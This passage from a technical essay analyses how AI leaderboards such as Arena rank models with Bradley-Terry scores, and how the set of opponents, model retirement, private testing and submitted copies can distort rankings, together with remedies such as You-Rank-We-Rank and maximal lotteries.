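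Another option is to use a fixed group of anchors. *JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026) tests translation between Japanese and English by comparing each new model with 20 anchors on 70 texts, which takes 1,400 judgments and costs about $7 per model. The anchors' overall win rates range from about 2% to 96%, so most new models will face some opponents of similar strength. The benchmark fits Bradley-Terry scores to the anchors and one new model at a time, so adding other new models can't change that model's score.

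The score still depends on which 20 anchors Lin and Lensenmayer picked, and many of the comparisons are with opponents that are much too strong or too weak. A scale built this way can also leave little room for models stronger than the best anchor. Lin and Lensenmayer convert the results to a score from 0 to 10, and their strongest anchor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, already gets 9.94.

The best-known benchmarks still use single anchors, some of them old. The evaluation toolkit EvalScope uses GPT-4 Turbo for AlpacaEval and GPT-4-0314 for the original Arena-Hard. Even the small Gemma model in the earlier temperature experiments reached a length-adjusted win rate of 72% against GPT-4 Turbo.

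Arena-Hard-v2.0 has a newer anchor, o3-mini. NeMo Skills, another toolkit, uses o3-mini settings for the benchmark, and Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2* lists o3-mini at exactly 50, the score an anchor gets against itself. o3-mini was a good choice for the 22 models in the study, where it had the highest informative rate, but newer models have since surpassed it. LLM Stats' *Arena-Hard v2* shows an average score of 66% for 16 models and 86% for the leader, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. A comparison at 66% still provides about 90% as much information about a model's Bradley-Terry score as one at 50%. At 86%, it provides less than half as much, so the leader needs about twice as many prompts for an equally precise score.

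## How does the set of models on a public leaderboard affect their scores?

On a public leaderboard, a model's opponents are the other models, and that set keeps changing. A benchmark with an anchor, by contrast, uses one opponent until the operator replaces it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, five models joined the text leaderboard in the first 22 days of October 2026. Arena decides which models to admit, how often to show them and when to stop showing them.

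### How Arena picks opponents

Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena accepts models that the public can download or use online, and lists each one once it has at least 1,000 votes and its rating has settled. Developers can also test unreleased models under code names, but every comparison must include at least one public model, and at least 20% must be between two public models.

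Arena usually gives public models equal chances of being drawn, but it can adjust those chances to protect the leaderboard or improve users' experience. A version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, gave the example of showing new or leading models more often.

Arena can retire a model if the public can no longer use it, if there is a newer version in the same series, or if several companies offer cheaper models with higher Arena scores. The last rule creates a feedback loop, because scores affect which models remain as opponents, and those opponents affect later scores.

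Retired models still influence the ranking. In August 2025, Arena explained that it keeps votes on them in the calculation even when it no longer lists them, because a listed model's results against them are evidence of its strength. The ranking therefore depends on more models than the leaderboard shows.

### What reweighting corrects

To give every pair equal influence, Chiang and colleagues choose the scores that minimize

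Σ (1/P(pair)) × ℓ(vote)

The sum runs over all votes. P(pair) is the chance that the site draws that pair of models, and ℓ(vote) is the log loss for that vote. If the site draws one pair a tenth as often as another, each vote on the rarer pair counts ten times as much, so over many votes the two pairs have equal influence.

In the earlier example, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 55% and B beats C 70%. Suppose A against B makes up 10% of a site's comparisons and each of the other two pairs makes up 45%. An unweighted fit puts B about 53 points above A. Reweighting multiplies each vote between A and B by 10 and every other vote by about 2.2, which puts A 12 points ahead, the same result as comparing all pairs equally often.

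The correction makes the result less precise, because a few heavily weighted votes now determine a third of it. In this example, 1,000 reweighted votes are about as informative as 620 votes spread evenly. When Arena introduced an improved reweighting scheme in July 2025, it warned that confidence intervals would widen and more models would be tied.

### Are the scores unbiased?

Arena claims that this reweighting keeps its scores unbiased however it sets the sampling probabilities. If the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, sampling doesn't bias the scores even without reweighting, as explained earlier. If Bradley-Terry is misspecified, the claim is true only in a limited sense. Reweighting estimates the scores that would result if every pair on the roster met equally often, and those scores depend on which models are on the roster.

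Chiang and colleagues' calculation requires every pair of models to have some chance of being drawn, but a model retired in 2024 can't be paired with one released in 2026, and reweighting the existing votes can't replace the missing ones. The 427 models on the November 2026 text leaderboard form 90,951 pairs, so 9.2 million votes would provide about 100 per pair if they were spread evenly. In practice, models from different periods may share no votes, and how their scores compare then depends on shared opponents or a longer chain of opponents linking them.

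Weighting every pair of models equally also gives more influence to companies that list many versions. In July 2026, Arena added Claude Opus 5 to its text leaderboard at two effort settings, "high" and "max", and then added three versions of GPT-5.6. On its image leaderboard, it listed versions of ByteDance's Seedream 4 hosted by an outside company, fal.ai, as separate entries. Each entry counts as another opponent for every other model, no matter how similar it is to an existing entry. Companies have ordinary reasons for offering several versions, so a leaderboard can fill up with near-duplicates even if no one is trying to manipulate it.

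One new model is unlikely to change who leads a large roster, but many similar new models could. In November, first and second place were 7 points apart. Against an opponent 200 points weaker, a 7-point advantage raises the win rate by about 0.7 percentage points, which is equivalent to about three wins over 427 such opponents. If the second-placed model beat each newcomer 5 percentage points more often than the leader did, about 60 newcomers would close the gap. If the difference were 20 percentage points, 16 would be enough.

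This estimate assumes that scores follow average win rates exactly. Arena's fit also adjusts for factors such as voters' tendency to favor the answer on the left in some comparisons, so scores follow average win rates only approximately.

### Does being shown more often help?

Singh and colleagues measured how often Arena showed different companies' models between January and March 2025. For each company, they recorded the highest share of a single day's comparisons that any one of its models appeared in. This peak was 34% for both Google and OpenAI, 22.0% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a small startup.

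These are daily maximums, so they exaggerate typical differences. The researchers sampled about 5,800 comparisons over the three months, or about 65 per day if they collected them evenly. At that rate, a model that Arena always showed in 20% of comparisons would exceed 30% on a couple of days by chance. Still, chance can't easily explain a tenfold difference. In its reply, Arena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. It added that the largest companies often have several of the best models.

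The two sides also disagreed about how much of the data went to open models. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% and put the share at 40.9%, arguing that the lower figure left out models with downloadable weights, such as Llama and Gemma. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and 29.7% to models with downloadable weights. Together these make 38.6%, so most of the disagreement was about which models count as open.

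With reweighting, showing a model more often mainly makes its score more precise. Chiang and colleagues proposed choosing pairs of models for this purpose, drawing each pair in proportion to how much one more vote would narrow its confidence interval. In their simulation, drawing pairs at random took 54% more votes than this method to estimate pairwise win rates equally well, but only 5% more to estimate the scores. Singh and colleagues found no evidence that Arena was using the method and recommend that it do so.

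Exposure can also help developers improve their models, because every comparison gives them a real user's prompt. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. The copies' win rates against Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did not improve. Arena objected that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. The experiment does suggest that a company whose models appear more often could learn more about what Arena's users ask, an advantage that reweighting can't correct.

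### Retiring models while the questions change

Between January 2024 and April 2025, Singh and colleagues tracked 243 public models and found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of them without announcing it. Its code listed only 47 as retired. Arena retired 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of those with downloadable weights and 89% of fully open-source ones. It promised to mark retired models more clearly, and its current policy refers to a public list.

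After a model is retired, its record stops growing, but users' questions continue to change. Singh and colleagues report that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons that it had been inserting into ordinary one-model chats since March. Models retired before March have no results from these comparisons, which involve longer and harder prompts and more coding.

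To show how retiring a model can affect other models' scores, Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. The first 1,000 comparisons were mostly on the first task, and the next 1,000 shifted toward the second. In one version they kept all four models throughout, and in the other they retired D halfway. Retiring D changed the order of the other three, moving B and C up and A down.

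B benefits because D is removed after the first phase, before the two are compared on the task where B does worse against D. B's recorded win rate against D therefore stays close to 90%, whereas it would have been 55% if they had been compared equally often on both tasks. Reweighting doesn't help, because it balances how often each pair is compared but not which questions are used.

The simulation shows what can happen, but it doesn't measure how much Arena's scores have changed. Singh and colleagues invented the win rates, and the reversal between tasks is extreme. There are also only four models, so D is one of just three opponents for each of the others. On a leaderboard with hundreds of models, retiring one would have much less effect, but retiring most of the older models at around the same time could have a larger effect.

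Singh and colleagues suggest retiring the lowest-scoring 30% of models in each of three groups (proprietary, downloadable and open-source) once their rankings have settled. This would treat the groups alike, but it would also leave new models with few weak opponents, so their scores would depend mostly on how they do against strong ones.

### Why the comparisons must be connected

If two models have never been compared directly, a Bradley-Terry fit can relate their scores only through other comparisons that link them. Suppose a leaderboard contains two groups of models, and nobody has compared a model from one group with a model from the other. Adding 100 points to every score in the first group changes none of the predictions for pairs that have been compared, so the scores fit the votes equally well whether the first group is far above the second or far below it.

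If one group of models wins every comparison with another, the best estimate of the distance between the groups is infinite, as it is for a single candidate that wins every vote. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that the scores are finite and unique only if, however the models are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. A tie between two groups meets this condition for them because it counts as a win for each.

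Adding a penalty for large scores keeps every score finite, but it can hide the fact that no votes compare models in one group with models in another. The penalty described earlier gives each of these unconnected groups an average score of zero. The best model in a weak group could then appear level with the best model in a strong one.

Having very few matches between two groups of models is almost as bad as having none. Suppose the only matches between the groups are 20 between one pair of models, and the model from the first group wins 14. The estimated gap between those two models is 147 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 166 points either way. Any error in that estimate shifts the whole first group relative to the second, and even millions of votes within the groups wouldn't reduce it.

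Singh and colleagues simulated comparisons among seven models whose true ratings ranged from 1000 to 1450. When any two models could be compared, 2,000 comparisons recovered the correct order. When the researchers restricted which pairs could be compared, the same number of comparisons put four of the seven models in the wrong place. The simulated votes followed the Bradley-Terry model, so the errors came from the pattern of comparisons and from chance.

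The researchers warn that Arena's comparisons could become disconnected as it retires models, but they don't show that this has happened. Disconnection seems unlikely as long as Arena keeps old votes and new models overlap with established ones. A more realistic concern is that models released several years apart might be connected only through long chains of comparisons. If the Bradley-Terry model is slightly wrong at each step, the errors can accumulate.

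### Copies in the middle of the ranking

Having many models on a leaderboard can also distort the gap between two models that are often compared. In the earlier example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. The right order is A, B, C, and a fit that gives all pairs equal weight finds it. But the fit can't match all three win rates, because A's win rate over B and B's over C together imply that A beats C only 57% of the time.

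| Copies of B | Predicted chance that A beats C |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78% |
| 10 | About 63% |
| Unlimited | 57% |

A's true win rate against C is 90% in every row. With one copy of B, the direct results between A and C make up a third of the comparisons that affect the scores. With ten copies, 20 pairs match a copy of B with A or C, and only one matches A with C, so the results against B carry more weight in the fit. A's lead over C falls from about 220 points to less than 100, although its win rate against C is unchanged.

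Weighting every pair equally doesn't prevent this, because each copy adds its own pairs. If a leaderboard publishes the direct results between A and C, someone choosing between them would do better to look at those than at the difference in their scores.

### How much does a ranking depend on a few votes or one model?

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) looked for the smallest changes to the data that would change a ranking. They used the slope and curvature of the Bradley-Terry fit to estimate how much each vote affects the gap between two models' scores. They then changed the most influential votes and refitted the scores to check the result.

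The main dataset contained 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. Removing five votes or reversing three was enough to put a different model first. In MT-Bench, which has 3,355 mostly expert judgments, the same change required removing 92 or reversing 46.

These numbers describe the most damaging votes the researchers could find. Changing 30 random votes barely affected the overall order of the Arena models. An average model in that dataset had about 1,800 comparisons, so reversing three results would typically move its score by only a point or two. First place was therefore probably close to a tie, or one of the leaders had unusually few votes. Arena now gives each model a range of possible ranks based on confidence intervals, which makes close results easier to recognize.

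Oyarhoseini and colleagues also asked how many changes it would take to produce a clear difference between two models. Removing two votes swapped the models ranked 22nd and 23rd on Arena, but putting one model's entire confidence interval above the other's required removing 19. Across their datasets, separating the intervals took about 13 times as many changes on average as swapping the ranks. Since 19 votes are only 0.03% of the Arena votes, the intervals offer little protection against someone who can choose which votes to remove.

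Choosing which models to compare with each other can also change which one ranks first. In one test, Oyarhoseini and colleagues added comparisons between chosen pairs and always recorded a win for the higher-rated model. Adding nine of these comparisons changed which model ranked first on Arena. An operator who could only choose the pairs would have less influence than this, because higher-rated models sometimes lose. If they won exactly as often as their scores predicted, extra comparisons would not change the scores on average. Extra comparisons would change the scores for pairs whose real win rates differ from the predictions. Arena's reweighting of votes is meant to limit that effect, but the study counted all votes equally, so its exact numbers don't apply to the current leaderboard.

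Finally, the researchers took the model that their method identified as most influential in each dataset and removed it, along with all its comparisons.

| Dataset | Share of comparisons removed | Competitors that changed rank | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 6.2% | 28 | 10 places |
| Arena, AI judge | 6.2% | 25 | 5 places |
| Vision Arena | 14.1% | 2 | 2 places |
| WebDev Arena | 23.2% | 5 | 2 places |
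| MT-Bench | 30.3% | 0 | None |
| NBA basketball | 0.5% | 27 | 13 places |

The amount of data removed doesn't explain the differences. Removing almost a third of MT-Bench's comparisons left the order unchanged, while removing one basketball team's games, 0.5% of the total, moved another team 13 places. The best predictor of a competitor's influence was how well connected it was. The basketball data covers every NBA season, so a team could be an important link between others that rarely or never met.

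Removing a model changes the opponents that the others are judged against, but it also discards votes, which makes the remaining scores less precise. The study doesn't separate these effects. One could test this by removing the same number of votes at random from the same models and seeing how much the ranking changes. If removing the model changed the ranking much more, the likely reason would be the mix of opponents or the links between models.

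These removals are a better test of excluding a model completely than of retiring it, because Arena normally keeps a retired model's votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues present them as a test of retiring a model from a leaderboard. Arena does sometimes discard votes for other reasons. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward.

### Ranking values instead of models

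Researchers can use the same methods to rank what a model values, as *Utility Engineering* did for states of the world. In such a study, the researchers write the options to be compared, which take the place of the models on a leaderboard.

Suppose a model faces many dilemmas in which two principles conflict. It chooses honesty over kindness in 60% of the dilemmas between those two, honesty over obedience in 55%, and kindness over obedience in 70%. These percentages match the A, B, C example, so honesty gets the highest Bradley-Terry score, 12 points above kindness. If the researchers replace "obedience" with "following the user's instructions" and "following the developer's instructions", and the model treats both exactly as it treated obedience, kindness comes first, 18 points above honesty, even though the model still chooses honesty over kindness in 60% of their conflicts.

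Researchers could test whether the ranking depends on the list of options by leaving out one option at a time, merging options that the model treats alike, and fitting the scores again. If the top value changes, the ranking partly reflects how they divided up the alternatives. Publishing the win rate for each pair would also let readers check whether the model chooses the top-ranked value over the second when the two conflict. *Utility Engineering* found that scores barely changed with temperature, but it compared scores for the same outcomes, so this finding doesn't show whether changing the list would affect them.

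## Can a developer gain rank by submitting copies of a model?

In earlier sections, copies changed rankings because judges disagreed in ways that no set of scores could reproduce. But a developer can also gain from copies when every vote follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Copies collect separate votes, so their scores differ slightly by chance, and people usually credit a developer with its best score.

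### Better odds from extra entries

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* gives a simple example. Suppose n developers each enter one model and all the models are equally good. Chance decides which comes first, so each developer wins with probability 1/n. If one developer enters k copies, the leaderboard has k + n − 1 equally good entries, and that developer wins with probability

k / (k + n − 1)

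With 20 developers, entering five copies raises one developer's chance from 5% to 21%. Entering 20 copies raises it to 51%.

Real models differ in quality, so whether a lucky copy gains rank depends on how many points luck adds. After v votes comparing a model with opponents of similar strength, its score has a standard error of about 347/√v points. On average, the highest score among several copies is too high by 0.56 times that error for two copies, 1.54 times for ten, 2.0 times for 27 and 2.25 times for 50. The table shows the resulting gain in points, ignoring ties.

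| Votes per copy | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

The gain from submitting copies of a model depends more on the number of votes than on the number of copies. Going from 10 copies to 50 raises the gain by less than half, while collecting ten times as many votes cuts it by about two thirds.

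A few points can still move a model several places. When *Strategic Candidacy* appeared in March 2026, Arena's top model beat the 20th-ranked model only 58% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 56 points, or about 3 points per place on average.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated the gain by resampling 4,676 Arena comparisons. A typical model in that sample had 163 votes, and publishing the best of 27 scores gained 45 points. At 3,464 votes, the median for a model joining the live leaderboard, the projected gain was 10 points. The formula above gives 54 and 12 points, respectively. Ties make results less variable, which may explain why Messing's figures are lower.

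The projection for AI judges is worse. With one judge and one prompt, the gain at 3,464 votes is still 41 points, because more comparisons don't average out the quirks of a particular judge or prompt. Averaging over three judges and five prompts cuts the gain to 7 points. These figures apply when a developer can repeat an evaluation under different settings and publish the best result. They don't apply to copies that all face the same judge and prompt, because the quirks would affect every copy alike.

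Copies also gain less on a benchmark with fixed questions. Two identical models that give the same answers get the same score, so entering both achieves nothing. On Arena, even identical copies face different users and prompts, so their scores can differ. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) studies fixed-question benchmarks, where a developer's variants tend to get the same questions wrong. In its scenarios, choosing the best of 27 such variants requires the same statistical correction as choosing the best of 5 to 19 unrelated ones.

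They also audited 394 claims that one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard was better than the next. Only three passed an ordinary significance test, even assuming nobody had tested hidden variants. Most small leads on a crowded leaderboard are therefore too uncertain to trust, whether or not a developer has exploited chance.

### The dispute over private testing

The argument about copies began in November 2024, when some of the researchers behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al.) asked Arena why it seldom showed a model they had submitted for the AI company Cohere. During those discussions, the researchers learned that some companies were privately testing several versions of an unreleased model at once.

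Researchers sampled Arena's comparisons from January to March 2025 and counted the unreleased models they could trace to each company. They found 27 from Meta, 10 from Google and one from Reka. Meta's models appeared in March, just before it released Llama 4. They found another 16 Meta models on Arena's vision leaderboard, bringing Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic labs.

In March, the researchers ran their own test by submitting the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B described in the first section, without telling Arena that they were identical. The copies scored 1069 and 1052. The researchers also submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some internal benchmarks. Those scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them.

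Meta released Llama 4 in April, and users soon questioned its place on Arena. In a statement that the blogger Willison (2025) quoted on April 8, Arena said that the listed model, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a version customized to appeal to human voters. Arena thought Meta should have made this clearer. It published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and added the version of Maverick that Meta had released on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

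When *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared later that month, Arena disputed several of its claims. Arena said its policy, published in March 2024, let any company test as many models as Arena had capacity for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also pointed out that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlapped. It gave their scores as 1069 ± 27 and 1054, the latter with a margin of 18 points on one side and 22 on the other.

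Chance can explain the gap, but the complaint was that a developer could publish the luckier score. Arena's margins imply standard errors of about 14 and 10 points, so publishing the better of two scores raises the published score by about 7 points on average.

The larger model's result is harder to attribute to chance. If its scores had similar margins, two equally good versions would differ by 38 points or more only about 3% of the time, so the versions may have differed in quality. However, the researchers describe the two scores as the extremes of what they observed, and comparing extremes probably exaggerates the difference.

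### A lucky score or a better model?

The sharpest disagreement was over a simulation in which Singh and colleagues drew the scores of a family of variants from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200 and recorded the highest. They reported that testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points.

Arena objects in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the size of this gain depends entirely on how much the simulated variants differ. The best of ten draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a 100-point gain requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. The two versions of Aya-Vision-32B suggest a standard deviation of about half that, and part of the gap between them was probably noise. One pair is very little evidence, but it gives no reason to expect a 100-point gain.

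The simulation also treated the scores it drew as the variants' true scores, so the winning variant was better than the average one. The graph therefore showed the benefit of choosing a better model, with no benefit from luck. Arena considers finding the best model a legitimate use of a leaderboard. When Arena simulated identical submissions using real data, the gain was only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the first table.

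In their abstract for the NeurIPS conference, Singh and colleagues give no figure for the simulated gain. They also no longer name Meta, referring instead to one provider that tested 27 private variants before releasing a model that took second place.

A developer's variants usually differ a little, and the one it picks wins through both quality and luck. If the variants' true scores have standard deviation τ and the measurement errors have standard deviation σ, a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the winner's expected lead over the average variant reflects a real difference in quality. The next table uses 27 variants and σ = 6 points, roughly the error after 3,000 votes.

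| Spread of the variants' true scores (τ) | Winner's measured lead over the average variant | Real improvement | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical copies) | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 6 | 17 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 12 | 27 | 21.5 | 5.5 |

As the variants differ more, the total gain rises but the part due to luck shrinks. A company testing 27 distinct versions of a model would therefore probably gain more from finding a better version than from luck.

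"Better" here means better at winning votes on Arena. A version tuned to please voters, like the customized Llama 4 model, can have a legitimate score from which users learn little about the model they can download, and collecting more votes would only confirm that score.

Testing many variants also gives a company more user prompts, which can help it adapt its models to Arena. Singh and colleagues report that the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

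### What fresh votes correct

Arena guards against lucky scores mainly by continuing to collect votes after a model's release. New votes don't tend to repeat the earlier luck, so the inflation in the score fades at a rate that depends on how Arena treats the old votes.

Suppose the highest-scoring of 27 copies has a score 13 points too high after 3,000 votes. If Arena keeps those votes, adding 2,000 new ones reduces the excess to about 8 points, and reducing it to 1.3 points takes 27,000 new ones. If Arena discards the old votes, the expected excess disappears immediately, although the new score is noisier until enough votes arrive. *Strategic Candidacy* therefore concludes that private testing gives no advantage from luck as long as the public ranking uses only votes collected afterwards.

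In its 2025 reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Under the current policy, Arena marks the score of any model it tested anonymously before release as preliminary until the model has "enough" fresh votes. This covers more models than the original promise, but Arena no longer specifies how many votes are enough. It also doesn't specify whether the earlier votes still count after the label is removed.

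Developers can still test several unreleased variants at once, subject to Arena's capacity. Each variant stays on the site until its rating is stable or the developer withdraws it. Arena shares the results only with the developer. If a model is already public, the developer can't stop the test once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score.

Newer rules address the kind of confusion that Llama 4 caused. A company that wants a leaderboard score before general release must publicly commit to releasing the model within two weeks and confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ.

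Singh and colleagues recommended stricter limits, with a ban on withdrawing scores and a public cap on private tests, such as three variants at a time per company. Yang and Chen suggested that leaderboards ask developers how many candidates they tested, or score the chosen model on data that wasn't used to choose it. The second option is more reliable because it doesn't depend on developers reporting their tests accurately.

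### When does one more copy help?

Rules on private testing don't prevent a developer from entering copies publicly. *Strategic Candidacy* studies this case, assuming that every vote follows the Bradley-Terry model, that all entries are public, and that developers want to come first on particular leaderboards, such as those for all models, open-weight models or cheap models.

Adding a copy has two effects. The *lottery-ticket effect* is the extra chance of a lucky score, which always helps the developer. The *new-competitor effect* is the slight change that votes between the copy and the existing models make to every fitted score. This change can help or hurt the developer. The researchers prove that the new-competitor effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes per pair.

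According to the paper's main theorem, adding another copy of a model increases its developer's expected benefit if the leaderboard has enough models and enough votes per pair. The theorem applies when the model has a reasonable chance of winning leaderboards that the developer cares about, and there is also a reasonable chance that none of the developer's models wins. A copy doesn't help the developer if the model has no chance of winning or is certain to win.

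The theorem requires many votes to make the new-competitor effect smaller than the lottery-ticket effect. But more votes also reduce luck and make the order of most models clear, so fewer models have an uncertain chance of winning. Copying therefore remains worthwhile mainly where the leaders are almost tied.

To estimate how many places a developer could gain by submitting copies, the researchers treated Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026 as the models' true scores. They added between one and five copies of a model, simulated votes for every pair, refitted the scores and recorded the highest place any copy reached. They repeated this for each model on Arena's largest leaderboards.

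A single copy raised some models by seven or more places. The largest gains, about eight places, were on the coding, expert and multi-turn leaderboards, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair on average. Gains on the main text leaderboard were much smaller because it had more votes per pair. Each further copy added a little less than the one before.

Models in crowded parts of the ranking gained the most, because a few extra points moved them past several rivals. The best and worst models gained almost nothing. A company that already leads a leaderboard therefore has less reason to copy its model than a company in the middle.

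These gains come from a simulation of a deliberately favorable case, in which voters behave exactly as the ranking method assumes. The simulation also gave every pair of models the same number of votes, while Arena varies how often it shows each model. A developer could therefore gain a different number of places on the live site, but the basic advantage would remain.

### Copying a competitor's model

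A developer might also benefit from copies of someone else's model. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested this on more than 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. For each target model, they looked for the other model whose copies would help it most, then added as many as ten of those copies. Most targets rose one to seven places, and one rose from 19th to 4th.

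These gains come from the dependence on average win rates explained in the second section, not from extra chances at a lucky score.

The experiment probably overstates the gains. Each added copy came with the original model's recorded results, including any lucky ones, and the researchers chose the opponent whose results favored the target most. Real copies would receive new votes, so some of the apparent advantage would disappear. On Arena, a developer would also have to get around the rule that the leaderboard lists only first-party models.

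### You-Rank-We-Rank

*Strategic Candidacy* proposes a remedy for copies of a developer's own models, called *You-Rank-We-Rank*. It works as follows.

1. Each developer submits its models and ranks them from best to worst.
2. The platform collects votes and fits Bradley-Terry scores as usual.
3. The platform compares each model's score with those of all the models its developer ranked above it, and gives the model the lowest of these scores, including its own.
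4. The platform ranks all the models by their corrected scores. If a developer's own models tie, its ranking breaks the tie.

For example, suppose a developer ranks four models in the order P, Q, R, S.

| Model | Fitted score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1490 | 1490 |
| Q | 1505 | 1490 |
| R | 1470 | 1470 |
| S | 1482 | 1470 |

Q scored higher than P, but the developer ranked P first, so Q can't keep the extra 15 points. S loses 12 points for the same reason.

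The rule removes the lottery-ticket effect because the developer has to choose its favorite copy before it knows which will score higher. In the Aya-Vision-8B case, if Cohere had ranked the copy that scored 1069 first, its best corrected score would have been 1069. If it had ranked the other copy first, both would have received 1052. The copies were identical, so Cohere could only have guessed, and its best score would have averaged 1060.5. It could expect the same average from submitting one copy with the same two possible scores.

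The same reasoning applies to any number of copies. No copy can score higher than the one its developer ranked first, so that copy's score is always the developer's best.

There is a precedent in peer review, where the machine learning conference ICML had authors rank their own papers in a 2023 experiment to test a method for correcting reviewers' scores. When scores contradict an author's ranking, the method averages them instead of taking the lowest. If a developer ranked two identical models, averaging would remove only half the gain from luck, because the developer would keep the full gain when its guess matched the scores and lose nothing on average when it didn't.

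You-Rank-We-Rank doesn't require the platform to detect copies, which is a major advantage because companies often keep their models' weights secret and could make small changes to disguise a copy. The new-competitor effect remains, so the protection is only approximate. In the simulations, the average gain from copying was about zero, although some models rose by up to two places on leaderboards with few votes per pair.

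The method can also make the scores more accurate. If every developer ranks its models correctly, the largest error on the leaderboard stays the same or shrinks. Suppose no fitted score is wrong by more than 10 points. The models ranked above Q are at least as good as Q, so none of their fitted scores can be more than 10 points below Q's true score. Lowering Q's score to the lowest of these therefore can't make it more than 10 points too low. Q's score can't end up more than 10 points too high either, because the method never raises a score.

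In simulations on six Arena leaderboards, correct developer rankings brought the overall order closer to the true one, often by many tens of swaps between neighboring models.

### What if developers rank their models wrongly?

A developer may have a reason to misreport which of its models is better. Suppose it has a closed model with a true score of 1460 and an open-weight model with a true score of 1455. Neither can win the overall leaderboard, but the open model could win the leaderboard for open-weight models. If the developer honestly ranks the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model will also lower the open model's score. With standard errors of 10 points, ranking honestly lowers the open model's score by about 3.5 points on average. The developer can avoid this loss by ranking the open model first.

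The closed model then can't score above 1455, even with unlimited votes. The error is small here, but if a developer ranked its weakest model first, all its other models would fall to that model's score.

Honest mistakes have the same effect. To test how much they matter, the researchers added random errors to the developers' rankings. The corrected leaderboards usually remained more accurate than the ordinary ones. The benefit disappeared only when the number of swaps needed to correct the errors was comparable to the number of models.

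Developers could reduce such mistakes by testing their models privately first. A company with five models has only ten pairs to compare, so it needs far fewer votes than a full leaderboard. The platform would have to leave those votes out of the public ranking.

The researchers also propose two variants. The *uncertainty-aware* version uses a developer's ranking only for models whose confidence intervals overlap. Once there are enough votes to separate two models, the developer's ranking of them no longer matters, so even a completely wrong ranking can't distort the final order forever. The intervals must hold for every model at once, so they are wider than ordinary ones. If they fail, submitting copies may again improve a developer's rank, so the guarantee is weaker by the probability of that failure.

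The *local* version corrects scores separately within each leaderboard. In the example, the closed model isn't on the open-weight leaderboard, so it can't lower the open model's score there. The researchers prove that honest ranking is then a developer's best strategy with any number of votes, provided it submits one copy of each model. The disadvantage is that two models can appear in one order on the overall leaderboard and in the opposite order on a specialized one. The platform also has to define every leaderboard explicitly, because it can't correct the scores for a selection users make themselves.

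Neither variant solves the problem of timing. The guarantee assumes that developers submit and rank all their models before any votes arrive, but a real leaderboard adds models continuously. A developer could submit one copy, see its score, then submit another and rank it above the first. Lower-ranked models can't reduce the new copy's score, so each new copy would be another chance to score high by luck. The platform couldn't simply forbid developers from ranking new models above old ones, because new models are usually better.

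## Which scoring methods are unaffected by copies, and at what cost?

You-Rank-We-Rank stops a developer from benefiting when one of its copies gets a lucky score, but the copies still serve as opponents and can shift other models' scores. Another family of methods removes that effect by weighting opponents according to the solution of a game between the candidates, rather than counting them all equally. Exact copies are interchangeable in the game, so together they get only the weight that one of them would get alone.

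### A game between candidates

Suppose two players each secretly choose a candidate. The player whose candidate is more popular wins the *majority margin* from the other player. The margin is the percentage of judges who prefer the winning candidate minus the percentage who prefer the losing one. In the earlier example, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 55% and B beats C 70%, so the first player's winnings are as follows.

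| First player's choice | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +20 | +10 |
| B | −20 | 0 | +40 |
| C | −10 | −40 | 0 |

A player can also choose at random. A *maximal lottery* is a set of probabilities that at least breaks even on average, whatever the other player chooses. If M(x, y) is the margin of x over y and p(x) is the probability of choosing x, then

Σ p(x) M(x, y) ≥ 0 for every candidate y

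where the sum runs over x. Peter Fishburn proposed this method in 1984. As Brandl and Brandt (2026) explain in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery exists, and there is exactly one if an odd number of voters rank the candidates without ties.

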